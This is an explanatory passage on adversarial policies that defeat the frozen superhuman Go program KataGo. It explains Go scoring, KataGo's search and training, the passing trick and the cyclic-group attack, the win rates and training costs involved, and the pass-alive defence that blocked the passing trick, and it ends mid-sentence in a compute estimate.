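# Adversarial Policies That Defeat Frozen Superhuman Go Programs

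## Go, KataGo and what it means for an opponent to be frozen

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a second program trained to play against one fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against that copy, but it loses to a novice.

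The novice, one of the researchers, beat the program by 36.5 points playing Black and by 65.5 playing White. Wang and colleagues also put the program on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Even against people, however, the program planned its moves by predicting KataGo's replies. The researchers conjecture that a better model of its human opponents would not have helped much, since its skill carries over poorly even to other versions of KataGo.

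Researchers call the program under attack the *victim*. The *adversary* is a program trained to beat that victim with legal moves rather than to play Go well.

### Capture, life and scoring in Go

The experiments on KataGo use a slightly modified version of the ten-line rules in Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* (2014). Black and White take turns, Black first, placing a stone of their own colour on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group *captures* it and removes all its stones from the board. A group with exactly one liberty is in *atari*, and the opponent can capture it on their next turn unless its owner prevents it.

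Whether a group is permanently safe from capture often depends on the empty points inside it. In the position below, Black (X) has a group on the lower edge of the board, and White (O) has surrounded it with stones that are safe from capture.

```
    A B C D E F G
3   . O O O O O .
2   O X X X X X O
1   O X . . . X O
```

Black's only liberties are C1, D1 and E1. If Black plays D1, the two remaining liberties are separate. White cannot fill both at once, and a white stone on either would have no liberties and would be removed immediately. Players call such enclosed points *eyes*, and a group with two eyes is *alive*, because the opponent can never capture it. If White plays D1 first, Black can no longer make two eyes. Black can capture the intruding stones, but each capture leaves a smaller space for White to play into, until White captures the whole group. The group is therefore *dead*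 as soon as White plays D1, although all its stones are still on the board.

Human players seldom carry out such captures. When the game is over, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs have no way to reach such an agreement, so KataGo uses rules that allow automatic scoring. Under these rules, called *area scoring*, a player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in a region that touches only their stones. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player, even if the only white stone touching it is one that any human would call dead. White, who moves second, receives a fixed bonus called *komi*, which is 6.5 points in the games of Wang and colleagues. The half point rules out ties. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two consecutive passes end the game.

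In the experiments, the count is amended so that enemy stones in *pass-alive territory* are removed first. KataGo's published rules define a *pass-alive* group as one that the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row, such as the two-eyed group above. Pass-alive territory is a region enclosed by such groups in which at most one point is not adjacent to them. A dead stone in a larger, looser area stays on the board, so the empty points around it count for neither player.

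Tromp and Taylor's rules also forbid any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones on the whole board. Without this ban, two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, a situation known as *ko*. A player who has just lost a stone in a ko must therefore play elsewhere before recapturing. Go players call this rule *positional superko* because only the arrangement of stones matters, not whose turn it is.

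### How KataGo chooses a move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo. Its core is a neural network whose input shows, point by point, where the stones are, which of them have one, two or three liberties, where the last five moves were played, and which points the ko rule forbids. The input also includes the komi and the rules in force. The network's two main outputs are called the *policy network*, which gives a probability to every possible move, including passing, and the *value network*, which estimates the chance of winning.

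The body of the network is convolutional. Most of its layers compute new values for each point from the three-by-three neighbourhood around it, so information about a distant stone reaches a point only after several layers. Wu added a shortcut, *global pooling*, which summarises values over the whole board and feeds the summary back to every point. His first full-strength network had 20 blocks of layers. Wang and colleagues attacked a 40-block network, the strongest available when they did their main experiments in 2022.

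KataGo refines the network's first impressions by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of the search, a playout, starts from the present position and walks down the tree. At every fork it takes the move $c$ with the largest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}.$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average of the value network's estimates over the positions already explored beyond $c$, $P(c)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, and $N(c)$ is the number of earlier playouts that went through $c$. When a playout reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds the position, runs the network on it and updates the averages. After the last playout, KataGo picks a move based on how many playouts each candidate received, usually the one with the most.

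The first term of the formula steers the search towards moves with a high estimated value, and the second towards moves with a high policy probability but few playouts so far. Suppose 100 playouts have passed through a position. A move with probability 0.5 that has received 80 of them gets a bonus of about 0.07. An untried move with probability 0.001 gets 0.011, so the search won't try it unless its estimated value is higher by nearly 0.06. Both terms depend on the network. Search can correct a misjudgement only where it reaches the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates correctly.

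The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before a move. With one visit, it doesn't search and plays directly from the policy network. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human above 128 visits. It used 4,096 visits in the games that produced the 97.3% result. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the superhuman threshold at 64 visits for a stronger KataGo network from December 2023.

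### Learning from games against itself

KataGo takes its training method from AlphaZero, a program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied to chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero starts with random weights and no knowledge beyond the rules. It plays games against itself (*self-play*), choosing the moves of both sides by tree search. The rules then give the result $z$ of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

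$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the value estimate $v$ towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the distribution of search effort over the moves, and the third keeps the weights small. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the policy alone. The policy therefore improves by imitating the search, and the improved network strengthens the search in the next batch of games.

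Wu kept this loop but greatly reduced the computing it needed, partly by training the network to predict the final score and which player will own each point at the end, as well as the result. After a loss, the training signal therefore shows which part of the board the network misjudged. His main run took 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips and produced 4.2 million games. The 2022 network took far more training, with some 57 million games and, by the estimate of Wang and colleagues, at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one chip).

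There were good reasons to expect self-play to remove weaknesses. If one copy of KataGo has a weakness that the other can find, the other wins games by exploiting it, and training adjusts the network to correct it. Go is also adversarial, so a program that wins on average does so against an opponent trying to make it lose. Wang and colleagues cite proofs, going back to George Brown's 1951 work on *fictitious play*, that idealised forms of self-play converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In fictitious play, each side repeatedly adopts the best response to the average of the other side's past play. In rock-paper-scissors, this ends with both players choosing each option a third of the time, and no opponent can beat that strategy on average.

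KataGo's training differs from the ideal in important ways. The proofs assume that each side finds the best reply in every round, but a network in training finds only a somewhat better reply than before. Fictitious play averages over the whole history of play, while at the end of Wu's run the network was learning from only the latest 22 million or so of 241 million training positions. The opponent is also always a near-copy. KataGo adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root of the tree to vary its games, but if neither copy ever steers towards a certain kind of position, the training data will hardly contain it and the network will lose no games by misjudging it. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that an opponent identical in strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the network in a local equilibrium. In Wu's run, each new network was also tested against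 the previous one and replaced it if it won at least 100 of their 200 games.

### A frozen opponent

A *frozen* victim keeps the same network and settings however many games it plays. It still responds to its opponent's moves, and its search has some randomness, so two games may differ. But it learns nothing from one game to the next, so an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it again, and the victim will be no better prepared.

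Frozen opponents are common. Anyone who trains a model and releases it with static weights has produced one, and the KataGo project publishes both its latest network and saved copies, or *checkpoints*, from its entire training history. Wang and colleagues chose to attack a fixed victim because such opponents are so common. An attacker who can run a copy of the program can give it any position and see its output, as many times as they like. A milder version of this happens on public Go servers, where people play the same KataGo bot repeatedly and adjust their strategy while the bot stays the same. The researchers remark that these people are, in a sense, already running adversarial attacks.

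Freezing one player's strategy also turns a two-player game into a single-agent problem, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability*. The frozen opponent becomes part of the environment, and the other player can learn to beat it by standard reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with wins as the reward. In self-play, by contrast, the opponent changes whenever the learner improves.

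### Best response and exploitability

The strategy that such a learner is looking for has a name. A *best response* to a strategy $\pi_i$ is the opposing strategy that holds it to its lowest expected result. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, Timbers and colleagues write it as

$$b(\pi_i) = \arg\min_{\pi_{-i}} v_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $v_i$ is the expected result for player $i$ and $\pi_{-i}$ ranges over everything the opponent could do. Let $v_i^*$ be the *game value*, the result that player $i$ gets when both sides play perfectly. The shortfall of $\pi_i$ in the worst case is then $\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$, and *exploitability* is the average shortfall over the two seats:

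$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\delta_1(\pi_1) + \delta_2(\pi_2)\big).$$

In Go, a win can be scored as 1 and a loss as 0. With perfect play and no ties, one colour always wins, so the game's values for the two colours add up to 1 and average one half. The exploitability of a Go program is therefore the win rate of its best response, averaged over both colours, minus one half. It ranges from 0 for a program that no opponent can beat more than half the time to 0.5 for one that some opponent can always beat. If an adversary wins 97.3% of its games, playing each colour equally often, its victim's exploitability is at least 0.473.

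Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree. Researchers have barely managed this for a form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, but Go has about $10^{170}$. For Go, they can instead train an adversary and measure how well it does. No adversary can do better than the true best response, so its result is a lower bound on exploitability, and the true value may be higher by an unknown amount.

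The gap between the loss an attack finds and the true worst case can be large. Timbers and colleagues measured it in a simplified poker game, using opponents crude enough that the worst-case loss can be calculated exactly. For a player who always calls, that loss, summed over both seats, is 2.33 big blinds a game. Their trained adversary found 1.61, and an older hand-designed method found 2.31. For a player who acts at random, the exact loss is 8.80; the trained adversary found 8.71 and the older method only 5.69. Either method alone would have badly underestimated the worst-case loss of one of the two players.

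A failed attack is weak evidence that a program is sound. The same researchers attacked a chess program of the AlphaZero type at different stages of its training. They found a way to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but none of the versions from 100,000 steps onwards. They think the adversary failed because it never chanced upon a first win and so had no wins to learn from, and they do not conclude that the later versions were sound.

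Exploitability would have a second drawback even if someone could compute it. If a Go program always plays the same move in the same position, and a single line of play takes it from a won position to a lost one, a best response will follow that line every time. The program then scores 0.5, the same as one that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues make this point with chess, where a strong player with one obscure weakness is better than a player who always resigns but gets the same score. They propose also measuring how much training it takes to find the weakness. KataGo was certain to have losing lines somewhere, since nobody can play a game as complex as Go perfectly. The open questions were how much training an attacker would need to find one, and whether it would be so deep that no human could have avoided it.

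Last, an adversary need not be good at anything except beating its target. A game is *transitive* among a set of players if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Elo ratings assume transitivity, since they give each player a single number and predict results from the difference. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, but some theorists had argued that games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger. The adversary of Wang and colleagues beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The researchers treat this cycle as the mark of a real attack, because a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would not expose a particular weakness. They also report how much compute each adversary took to train, because anyone could beat KataGo by training another KataGo for longer.

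## How an adversary is trained against frozen KataGo, and the passing trick it found first

Researchers first used simulated robots to train agents purely to beat a frozen opponent. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used humanoid figures that compete one-on-one, for example in a football penalty shootout. Other researchers had trained the figures by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze one figure's policy and trained a new opponent against it. The new opponent learned to win even though it could only move its own body and could not tamper with the victim's view of the game. The researchers then trained the victim further to resist this opponent, but when they repeated the attack, they found another opponent that beat it.

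These victims played their games much worse than people do, so the weakness could have come from self-play in general or just from the victims being mediocre players.

Timbers and colleagues tried a similar attack on Go, using the trained adversaries described above, which they call *approximate best responses*. Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero without search and 65% against the same program at 800 visits. The victim's strength is hard to judge because the program is proprietary and has no record against KataGo or any human. Wang and colleagues estimated it by adding rating differences through intermediate opponents. The estimate through the old program GNU Go places the victim among the world's top 300 players, while the estimate through the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol places it slightly above Lee.

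Another way to fool a Go program is to edit the position it is given, as Lan and colleagues (2022) did instead of playing legal games. A hand-built position helped to inspire the project to attack KataGo. In one that Wang and colleagues describe, Black has several disconnected columns of stones and wins simply by connecting two of them whenever White pushes in between. KataGo, playing both sides, lost as Black 48% of the time. But a program might never let an opponent reach such a position in a real game. The adversary in Wang and colleagues' main experiments starts from an empty board and makes only legal moves.

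### What the attacker may do and where it starts

The adversary has *gray-box access* to its victim, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position and see the output, but not the weights. KataGo's weights are public, but the researchers chose this limit, so the same attack would work on a commercial program that an attacker can run but not inspect.

The adversary trains by *victim-play*, a modified version of KataGo's own training procedure. KataGo learns through self-play, in which one network plays both colours and learns from the moves of both. In victim-play, the adversary plays one colour against the frozen victim and learns only from positions where it was its own turn, because learning from the victim's turns would teach it to imitate the victim. The rest of the training works as it does for KataGo.

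The adversary's network is small, with 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels (the number of values each layer computes per point). The 2022 KataGo network has 40 blocks and 256 channels, and needs nearly 50 times as much arithmetic to evaluate a position. During training, the adversary searches with 600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues switched off features that help make KataGo a versatile teaching tool, such as random komi and handicap games. They also dropped the rule that a new network must beat the previous one before replacing it, since training was stable without it. They kept KataGo's mix of board sizes, from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, with 35% of the games on the full board.

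The adversary's network starts with random weights. Starting from the victim's weights would break the gray-box limit, and the researchers also wanted the adversary to explore and find weaknesses rather than become a stronger Go player. But an adversary that starts from random weights loses almost every game against a strong victim, so it has hardly any wins to learn from, as in the failed attacks on chess programs. KataGo's extra training targets help because the network can learn something about Go from them even when it loses. Training against a *curriculum*, a series of victims of increasing strength, also helps.

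### The curriculum

In the attack on ordinary KataGo, the curriculum was six networks from KataGo's published training history, all playing without search. The first was checkpoint 127, the strongest network with 20 blocks, which had trained on 1.2 billion positions. The other five had 40 blocks, and the last of them, the 2022 network, had trained on 2.9 billion positions. The adversary moved on to the next network whenever its win rate against the current one exceeded 50%.

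Checkpoint 127 was a very easy first opponent. In a separate test, playing without search, it lost every game to a program that chose its moves at random but passed whenever KataGo had passed and ending the game would give the program the win.

Wang and colleagues used a much longer curriculum, with 28 stages, for their later attack on victims that could no longer be tricked into passing. The first 11 stages used networks without search, from a 6-block checkpoint up to the 2022 network. The remaining stages all used the 2022 network with increasing search, starting at 2 visits, then 4, then 8, and eventually reaching 131,072. To advance, the adversary needed a win rate above 50% against victims without search and above 75% against those with search. Leaving the heavy search until last also saved a great deal of computation, because the computation needed to generate a game grows in proportion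 to the victim's visits.

### Searching with the victim's own replies

To look ahead, a Go program has to predict its opponent's moves. In self-play it can use its own network, since the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did this would predict the moves it would make itself instead of the moves KataGo would make.

The search formula given earlier describes how the searching player chooses a branch. On the opponent's turns, ordinary search reverses it and takes the move $c$ with the smallest value of

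$$V(c) - 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)},$$

where $V(c)$ is still the value for the searching player. The search thus looks for the reply that is worst for the searcher. That is a sensible precaution against an unknown opponent, but it makes the search avoid any plan that works only if the opponent blunders. An adversary needs to find exactly such plans.

*Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search*, or A-MCTS, therefore uses the victim's network on the victim's turns. In the basic version, A-MCTS-S, the search draws a random reply $c$ from the victim's policy $\pi^v$ at the position $x$:

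$$c \sim \pi^v(x) \quad\text{on the victim's turn.}$$

On its own turns, the adversary still uses the earlier formula, but it counts positions differently. Each position gets a weight

$$
w(x)=
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if it is the victim's turn and the game is not over,}\\
1 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The search replaces the playout count $N(c)$ with $N^A(c)$, the sum of these weights over the positions explored from $c$ onwards, and $V(c)$ with the corresponding weighted average, $V^A(c)$. Value estimates for positions where the victim is to move therefore have no effect, which makes sense because the adversary's network trains only on positions where the adversary is to move. After the last playout, the adversary samples its move with probability proportional to $N^A(c)^{1/\tau}$, where a lower $\tau$ favours the most explored move more strongly.

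In a small example with invented numbers, the adversary can play a quiet move Q in its own corner or a fighting move F elsewhere. After Q, the victim's policy network gives a probability of 90% to passing, which lets the adversary pass too and win, and 10% to a capture that almost certainly wins the game for the victim. The adversary's policy network gives Q and F a probability of 0.5 each. The tree already contains one counted position beyond each move, so $N^A$ is 1 for both. The position after Q and a pass has an estimated value of 0.90 for the adversary, and the position after F and a solid reply has an estimated value of 0.30.

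| Playout | Score of Q | Score of F | Sampled reply to Q | New value | $V^A(Q)$ after the playout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 + 0.39 = 1.29 | 0.30 + 0.39 = 0.69 | pass | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 + 0.32 = 1.27 | 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 | capture | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.65 + 0.28 = 0.93 | 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85 | pass | 1.00 | 0.74 |

In playout 1, the search chooses Q because it has the higher score, then samples a pass for the victim. This leads to the position already in the tree, where the search tries a pass for the adversary. That pass ends the game, so the value of 1.00 comes from the rules and not from a network. In playout 2, the search samples the capture, and the average for Q drops. In playout 3, it samples another pass. There are now four counted positions beyond Q and one beyond F, so with $\tau=1$ the adversary plays Q with probability 0.8. With many more playouts, the average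 for Q would settle near 0.9.

Ordinary search would reject Q, which would be the right decision against a competent opponent. Once the search had found the capture, its rule for the opponent's turns would send nearly all further playouts there, and the average for Q would fall towards 0.05, well below F's 0.30.

The best-response search of Timbers and colleagues also draws the opponent's moves from the opponent's policy. Wang and colleagues say that their method is not a major conceptual advance, and that the results are striking partly because the attack is so simple.

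### How accurately to imitate the victim

A-MCTS-S leaves out some of what KataGo does. Even without search, KataGo runs its network on several rotated and mirrored copies of the board and averages the results. When it searches, its final move may differ from the policy network's first choice. Two other versions of A-MCTS account for these behaviors but require more compute.

| Version | How it predicts the victim's reply | When the prediction is accurate | Cost |
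|---|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Draws from the victim's policy network | Victim without search, apart from the averaging over rotated boards | One network evaluation per simulated turn |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Draws from the policy averaged over rotated and mirrored boards | Victim without search | Up to 8 times as much to simulate the victim |
| A-MCTS-R | Runs a new search for the victim at each of its turns | Victim with search, apart from randomness in that search | Multiplied by the number of visits simulated for the victim |

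The R stands for "recursive", since each search contains further searches. A-MCTS-R needs about 6,500 network evaluations for one move when it uses 200 visits and its victim uses 64. That is too slow for training against a strong victim, so the researchers used it mainly to see how much weaker an adversary is when it predicts its victim's moves poorly.

Simulating the victim's search can help the adversary even with far fewer visits than the victim uses. In five games against a victim with a million visits, a later adversary using A-MCTS-S++ lost a winning position. Wang and colleagues replayed the critical moves with A-MCTS-R. Simulating 10 visits for the victim was enough to find the right move in two of the five positions, and 100 visits were enough in three. Finding it in all five required 100,000. At 100 simulated visits, the adversary needs roughly 60,000 extra visits per move, still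 far fewer than the victim's million.

They also proposed training a copy of the victim's network to predict the victim's moves in games against the adversary. This is as fast as A-MCTS-S once the copy is trained, but starting from the victim's weights would break the gray-box limit. Starting from random weights would avoid that but would require a very large number of games.

### The passing trick

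The six-stage curriculum produced an adversary that won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the 2022 network playing without search. Training took about 92,000 games and 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the estimated compute used to train the 2022 network.

The adversary wins by building a small, secure territory in one corner and leaving most of the rest of the board to KataGo. It then scatters stones in KataGo's area that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes before capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

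The following position on a small board shows why KataGo loses. Black (X) is the victim, and White (O) is the adversary.

```
    A B C D E F G
7   . . . . . . .
6   . . . . X O .
5   . . . . . X .
4   X X X X . . .
3   O O O X . . .
2   . O O X . . .
1   O . O X . . .
```

White's corner is alive, with eyes at A2 and B1, and is worth nine points. The white stone at F6 is dead. Without it, Black would have 40 points to White's 9, before komi. But if both players pass now, the stone stays on the board, and the connected region of 30 empty points around it counts for neither player. Black gets nine points for its stones and White gets ten, so White wins by a point even before komi.

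The rule that removes stones from pass-alive territory does not help Black here, because Black's stones border only this one large region and so are not pass-alive. Black would have won easily if it had captured the stone at F6. Capturing it would not have lowered Black's score, since under area scoring a stone placed in one's own territory is worth the same as the empty point it fills.

Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's estimates in 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three without passing. In every game, its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score to within about two points at the same stage, so a neural network can learn to evaluate these positions. The researchers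 conjecture that KataGo evaluates them badly because they are very unlike its self-play training games.

Timbers and colleagues had found much the same weakness in the 2020 version of their paper, where their adversary beat a copy of AlphaZero at Go by exploiting the scoring at the end of the game. AlphaZero's policy network gave passing such a low probability that the search did not try it until the board was almost full. The value network then rated the outcome as a certain win. In one case, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but passing already had so many visits that the program chose it anyway. They guess that such boards came up only at the very beginning of AlphaZero's self-play training, and that it later lost the ability to evaluate them.

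The trained adversary is much better at this simple-looking trick than simple imitations are. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random moves around the edge of the board, and it won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network without search. Like their other hand-written attacks, it usually won only because of komi, and so almost never won as Black. The trained adversary wins with both colours, often by more than 50 points. One of the researchers, a weak player, tried to copy its style by hand. This failed against KataGo as configured for the experiments, and worked only against an online KataGo bot with a setting that made it more willing to pass. The adversary may therefore be placing its stones in some way that people have not yet understood.

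### What a little search does to the attack

The attack weakens sharply when KataGo searches. Using A-MCTS-S with 200 visits, the adversary won all 160 games against the 2022 network without search, but only 15.3% when KataGo used 8 visits. A-MCTS-R won 87.8% against the same 8-visit opponent, so part of the drop comes from A-MCTS-S imitating the victim badly. A-MCTS-R won only 8% at 16 visits, and neither method could exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits. Giving the adversary more visits did not help.

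The search formula suggests why so little is needed. After considering a pass, KataGo's search examines the opponent's possible replies. If the opponent also passes, the game ends, and the search gets an exact result, a loss, instead of the value network's confident estimate. A few playouts can be enough to find this loss.

The exact number of visits deserves little weight. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), the first version of the paper, reported a stronger attack that won 80% of games at 32 visits with A-MCTS-S and up to 54% at 64 visits. It did poorly from 128 visits on, which is around where the researchers estimate KataGo becomes superhuman. In both versions, then, the passing trick works against strong human-level play but not superhuman play.

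This adversary had trained only against victims that did not search, so the collapse also doesn't show that search removes the weakness. When Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary directly against a copy of AlphaZero that did search, it took much longer to find an end-of-game exploit, but it found one at every amount of search they tried.

### Is it only a quirk of the scoring rules?

A Go player could object that KataGo didn't really lose these games. In a game between people, the dead stones would have been removed and KataGo would have won by a wide margin. Timbers and colleagues note that human players would likewise have counted the games behind their own result as wins for AlphaZero.

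Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo trained under these rules and that they configured it to play by them. They also switched off a setting, meant for games with people, that makes KataGo more willing to pass.

The reply is right that this is a real mistake, since KataGo misjudged the game it was trained to play. But the objection limits what we can conclude from it. KataGo correctly judged which stones were dead and who controlled the board, but misjudged whether the game could safely end. People settle that question by agreement, and it seldom decides a game between them. The first version of the paper acknowledges a related limit, which is that a similar attack could not work in chess because chess ends with checkmate.

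### Forbidding the pass

Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick by adding a hand-written rule, the *pass-alive defence*, to KataGo's code. After each search, the rule sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. It also stops KataGo from playing inside that territory, because a program that cannot pass could otherwise fill in its own eyes and lose safe groups. The rule identifies pass-alive groups with a standard algorithm that David Benson published in 1976.

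The adversary lost every test game against KataGo with this defence, though the paper gives the number of games as 1,000 in one place and 1,600 in another. Since the defence changes little besides when KataGo may pass, these losses are good evidence that the adversary had been winning through the early pass rather than some other weakness.

The defence makes KataGo keep playing long after the result is clear. Games against the adversary grew from an average of 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game. The defence also depends on human knowledge of Go, whereas the appeal of AlphaZero's method is that it needs none beyond the rules of the game. People might not know how to write such a defence for a field they understand less well.

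It also created a new weakness in positions that Go players call *seki*. In the example below, assume that the stones along the outside belong to groups that are safe from capture.

```
    A B C D E
4   O O O X X
3   O X X O X
2   O X . O X
1   O X . O X
```

The four black stones in the middle and the three white stones next to them share their only two liberties, C1 and C2. If Black plays on either point, White plays on the other and captures the black stones. If White plays first, Black captures the white stones in the same way. Both players should leave the position alone and pass if nothing else is left to play.

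The defended KataGo often cannot pass. In one position from the paper, Black is ahead and the only unsettled area is a seki in the corner. Ordinary KataGo with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points. With the defence, it plays into the seki, loses its stones there and loses the game by 25.5 points.

The researchers trained an adversary against the defended program, starting from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random ones. That adversary repeatedly set up seki positions and beat the defended KataGo, but it lost to KataGo without the defence. Another adversary, trained from random weights through the 28-stage curriculum, found the cyclic attack, which beats KataGo with or without the defence.

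## The cyclic attack

The adversary that beats KataGo in 97.3% of games wins by capturing one very large group. KataGo builds this group around some of the adversary's stones until the group forms a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a *cyclic group*. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties one by one, while KataGo, far ahead on the rest of the board, plays elsewhere.

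Rings like this are rare in ordinary games. The researchers list them as a known weakness of Go programs, but they heard of it only after their adversary had found it. Nobody knew that an opponent could exploit it reliably, although professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo since 2019.

### A game from start to finish

An expert player on the team annotated a game in which KataGo plays Black, with 1,600 visits per move and the pass-alive defence. The adversary, as White, opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human playing Black would also have a large advantage in this position.

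On move 20, the adversary starts to form a square of four stones in one quarter of the board as bait. The stones are dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo. The annotator suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it leaves many white moves there unanswered.

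From move 74, the adversary brings the "dead" stones back into play to help surround the black stones in the top left. This takes more than a hundred moves. By then, the black stones form an isolated group that loops around and connects to itself.

On move 189, KataGo could still save the ring and win by a huge margin with any of several simple moves. The annotator thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might find one. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the ring can no longer escape. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot make up the loss.

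The invented position below shows the last step of such a capture. Assume that the white stones (O) around the outside are safe.

```
    A B C D E F G
7   O O O O O O O
6   O X X X X X O
5   O X O O O X O
4   O X O O O X O
3   O X O O . X O
2   O X X X X X O
1   O O O O O O O
```

The black ring and the white stones inside it share their only liberty, E3. If White plays there, the ring has no liberties and White captures its 16 stones. If Black plays there first, Black captures the eight white stones, and the space they leave is large enough for two eyes. Whoever moves first gets the whole block of 25 points, so a single move makes a difference of 50 points.

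In a real game, the ring usually has several liberties left when KataGo makes its mistake, and its owner can save it in more than one way. Tseng and colleagues, who studied later versions of the attack, recommend capturing the bait, the stones inside the ring. These have few liberties and cannot be defended, so an amateur could capture them virtually every time. The owner can also capture some of the stones around the outside, or connect the ring to another group.

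Most of these games end with a large winning margin. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ten sample games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it has almost nothing left if the trap fails.

### Win rates

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the following tests against the 2022 network.

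| KataGo's visits per move | Pass-alive defence | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | no | 50 | 72% |

The adversary trained only against victims with the pass-alive defence. Wang and colleagues tested it against victims without the defence to make sure it was not exploiting some oddity of the defence, as the seki adversary had done. They also checked that it was not winning by the passing trick.

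The defence weakens KataGo only slightly. At 2,048 visits, the defended version won 461 of 1,000 games against the undefended one. The defence stops nearly all of the simple hand-written attacks, even when KataGo doesn't search. The only one that still won occasionally was a program that mirrors its opponent's moves.

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at about 5,100, on a scale where the highest rating a person has reached is 3,877. The estimate assumes that strength is transitive, but the margin is so large that even a considerable error would not change the conclusion.

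The last two rows of the table are less certain. With 50 games, the 95% confidence interval around the 72% win rate runs from about 58% to 84%. The adversary therefore very probably wins more than half its games at ten million visits, but the drop from 82% could be due to chance. To finish these games in a reasonable time, the researchers also ran KataGo's search on many threads, 10 for a million visits and 1,024 for ten million. Parallel search tends to be weaker for the same number of visits, so a single-threaded KataGo might have done somewhat better.

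It would also have been impractical, because ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, used about a hundredth as much search when it played professionals.

The attack needs a fairly large board. In tests at 8,192 visits, the adversary built its ring and won games only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

### What the attack cost

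Training took 2,223 V100 GPU-days and about 1.01 million games. Most of that compute went into making the attack work against search. According to Tseng and colleagues, a checkpoint trained for 164 GPU-days could already beat the 2022 network without search. After 750 GPU-days, the adversary won 64.6% of its games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it won 94%. The last thousand GPU-days raised its win rate by less than two percentage points.

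Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train the 2022 network, while Tseng and colleagues estimate 10%. Both papers give the same figure for the adversary's compute but different estimates for KataGo's.

KataGo's developers reported that an earlier training run used 6,730 GPU-days to produce 1.23 billion training positions. Training of the 2022 network continued from there on machines lent by volunteers, and reached 2.90 billion positions by the end. Wang and colleagues assumed that the later positions took at least as much compute, on average, as the earlier ones. This gives a total of at least 15,881 GPU-days, and 2,223 GPU-days is 14.0% of that figure.

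The later positions in fact cost more. The earlier run had begun with small networks, which are cheap to run, and had used less search per move. Tseng and colleagues therefore took the cost per position from the last 118.5 days of that run, when the networks were large, and added a quarter for the extra search. With positions counted in millions, their estimate is

$$6730 + 1.25 \times \frac{5451}{760.8} \times (2898.8 - 1229.4) \approx 21{,}681 \text{ GPU-days},$$

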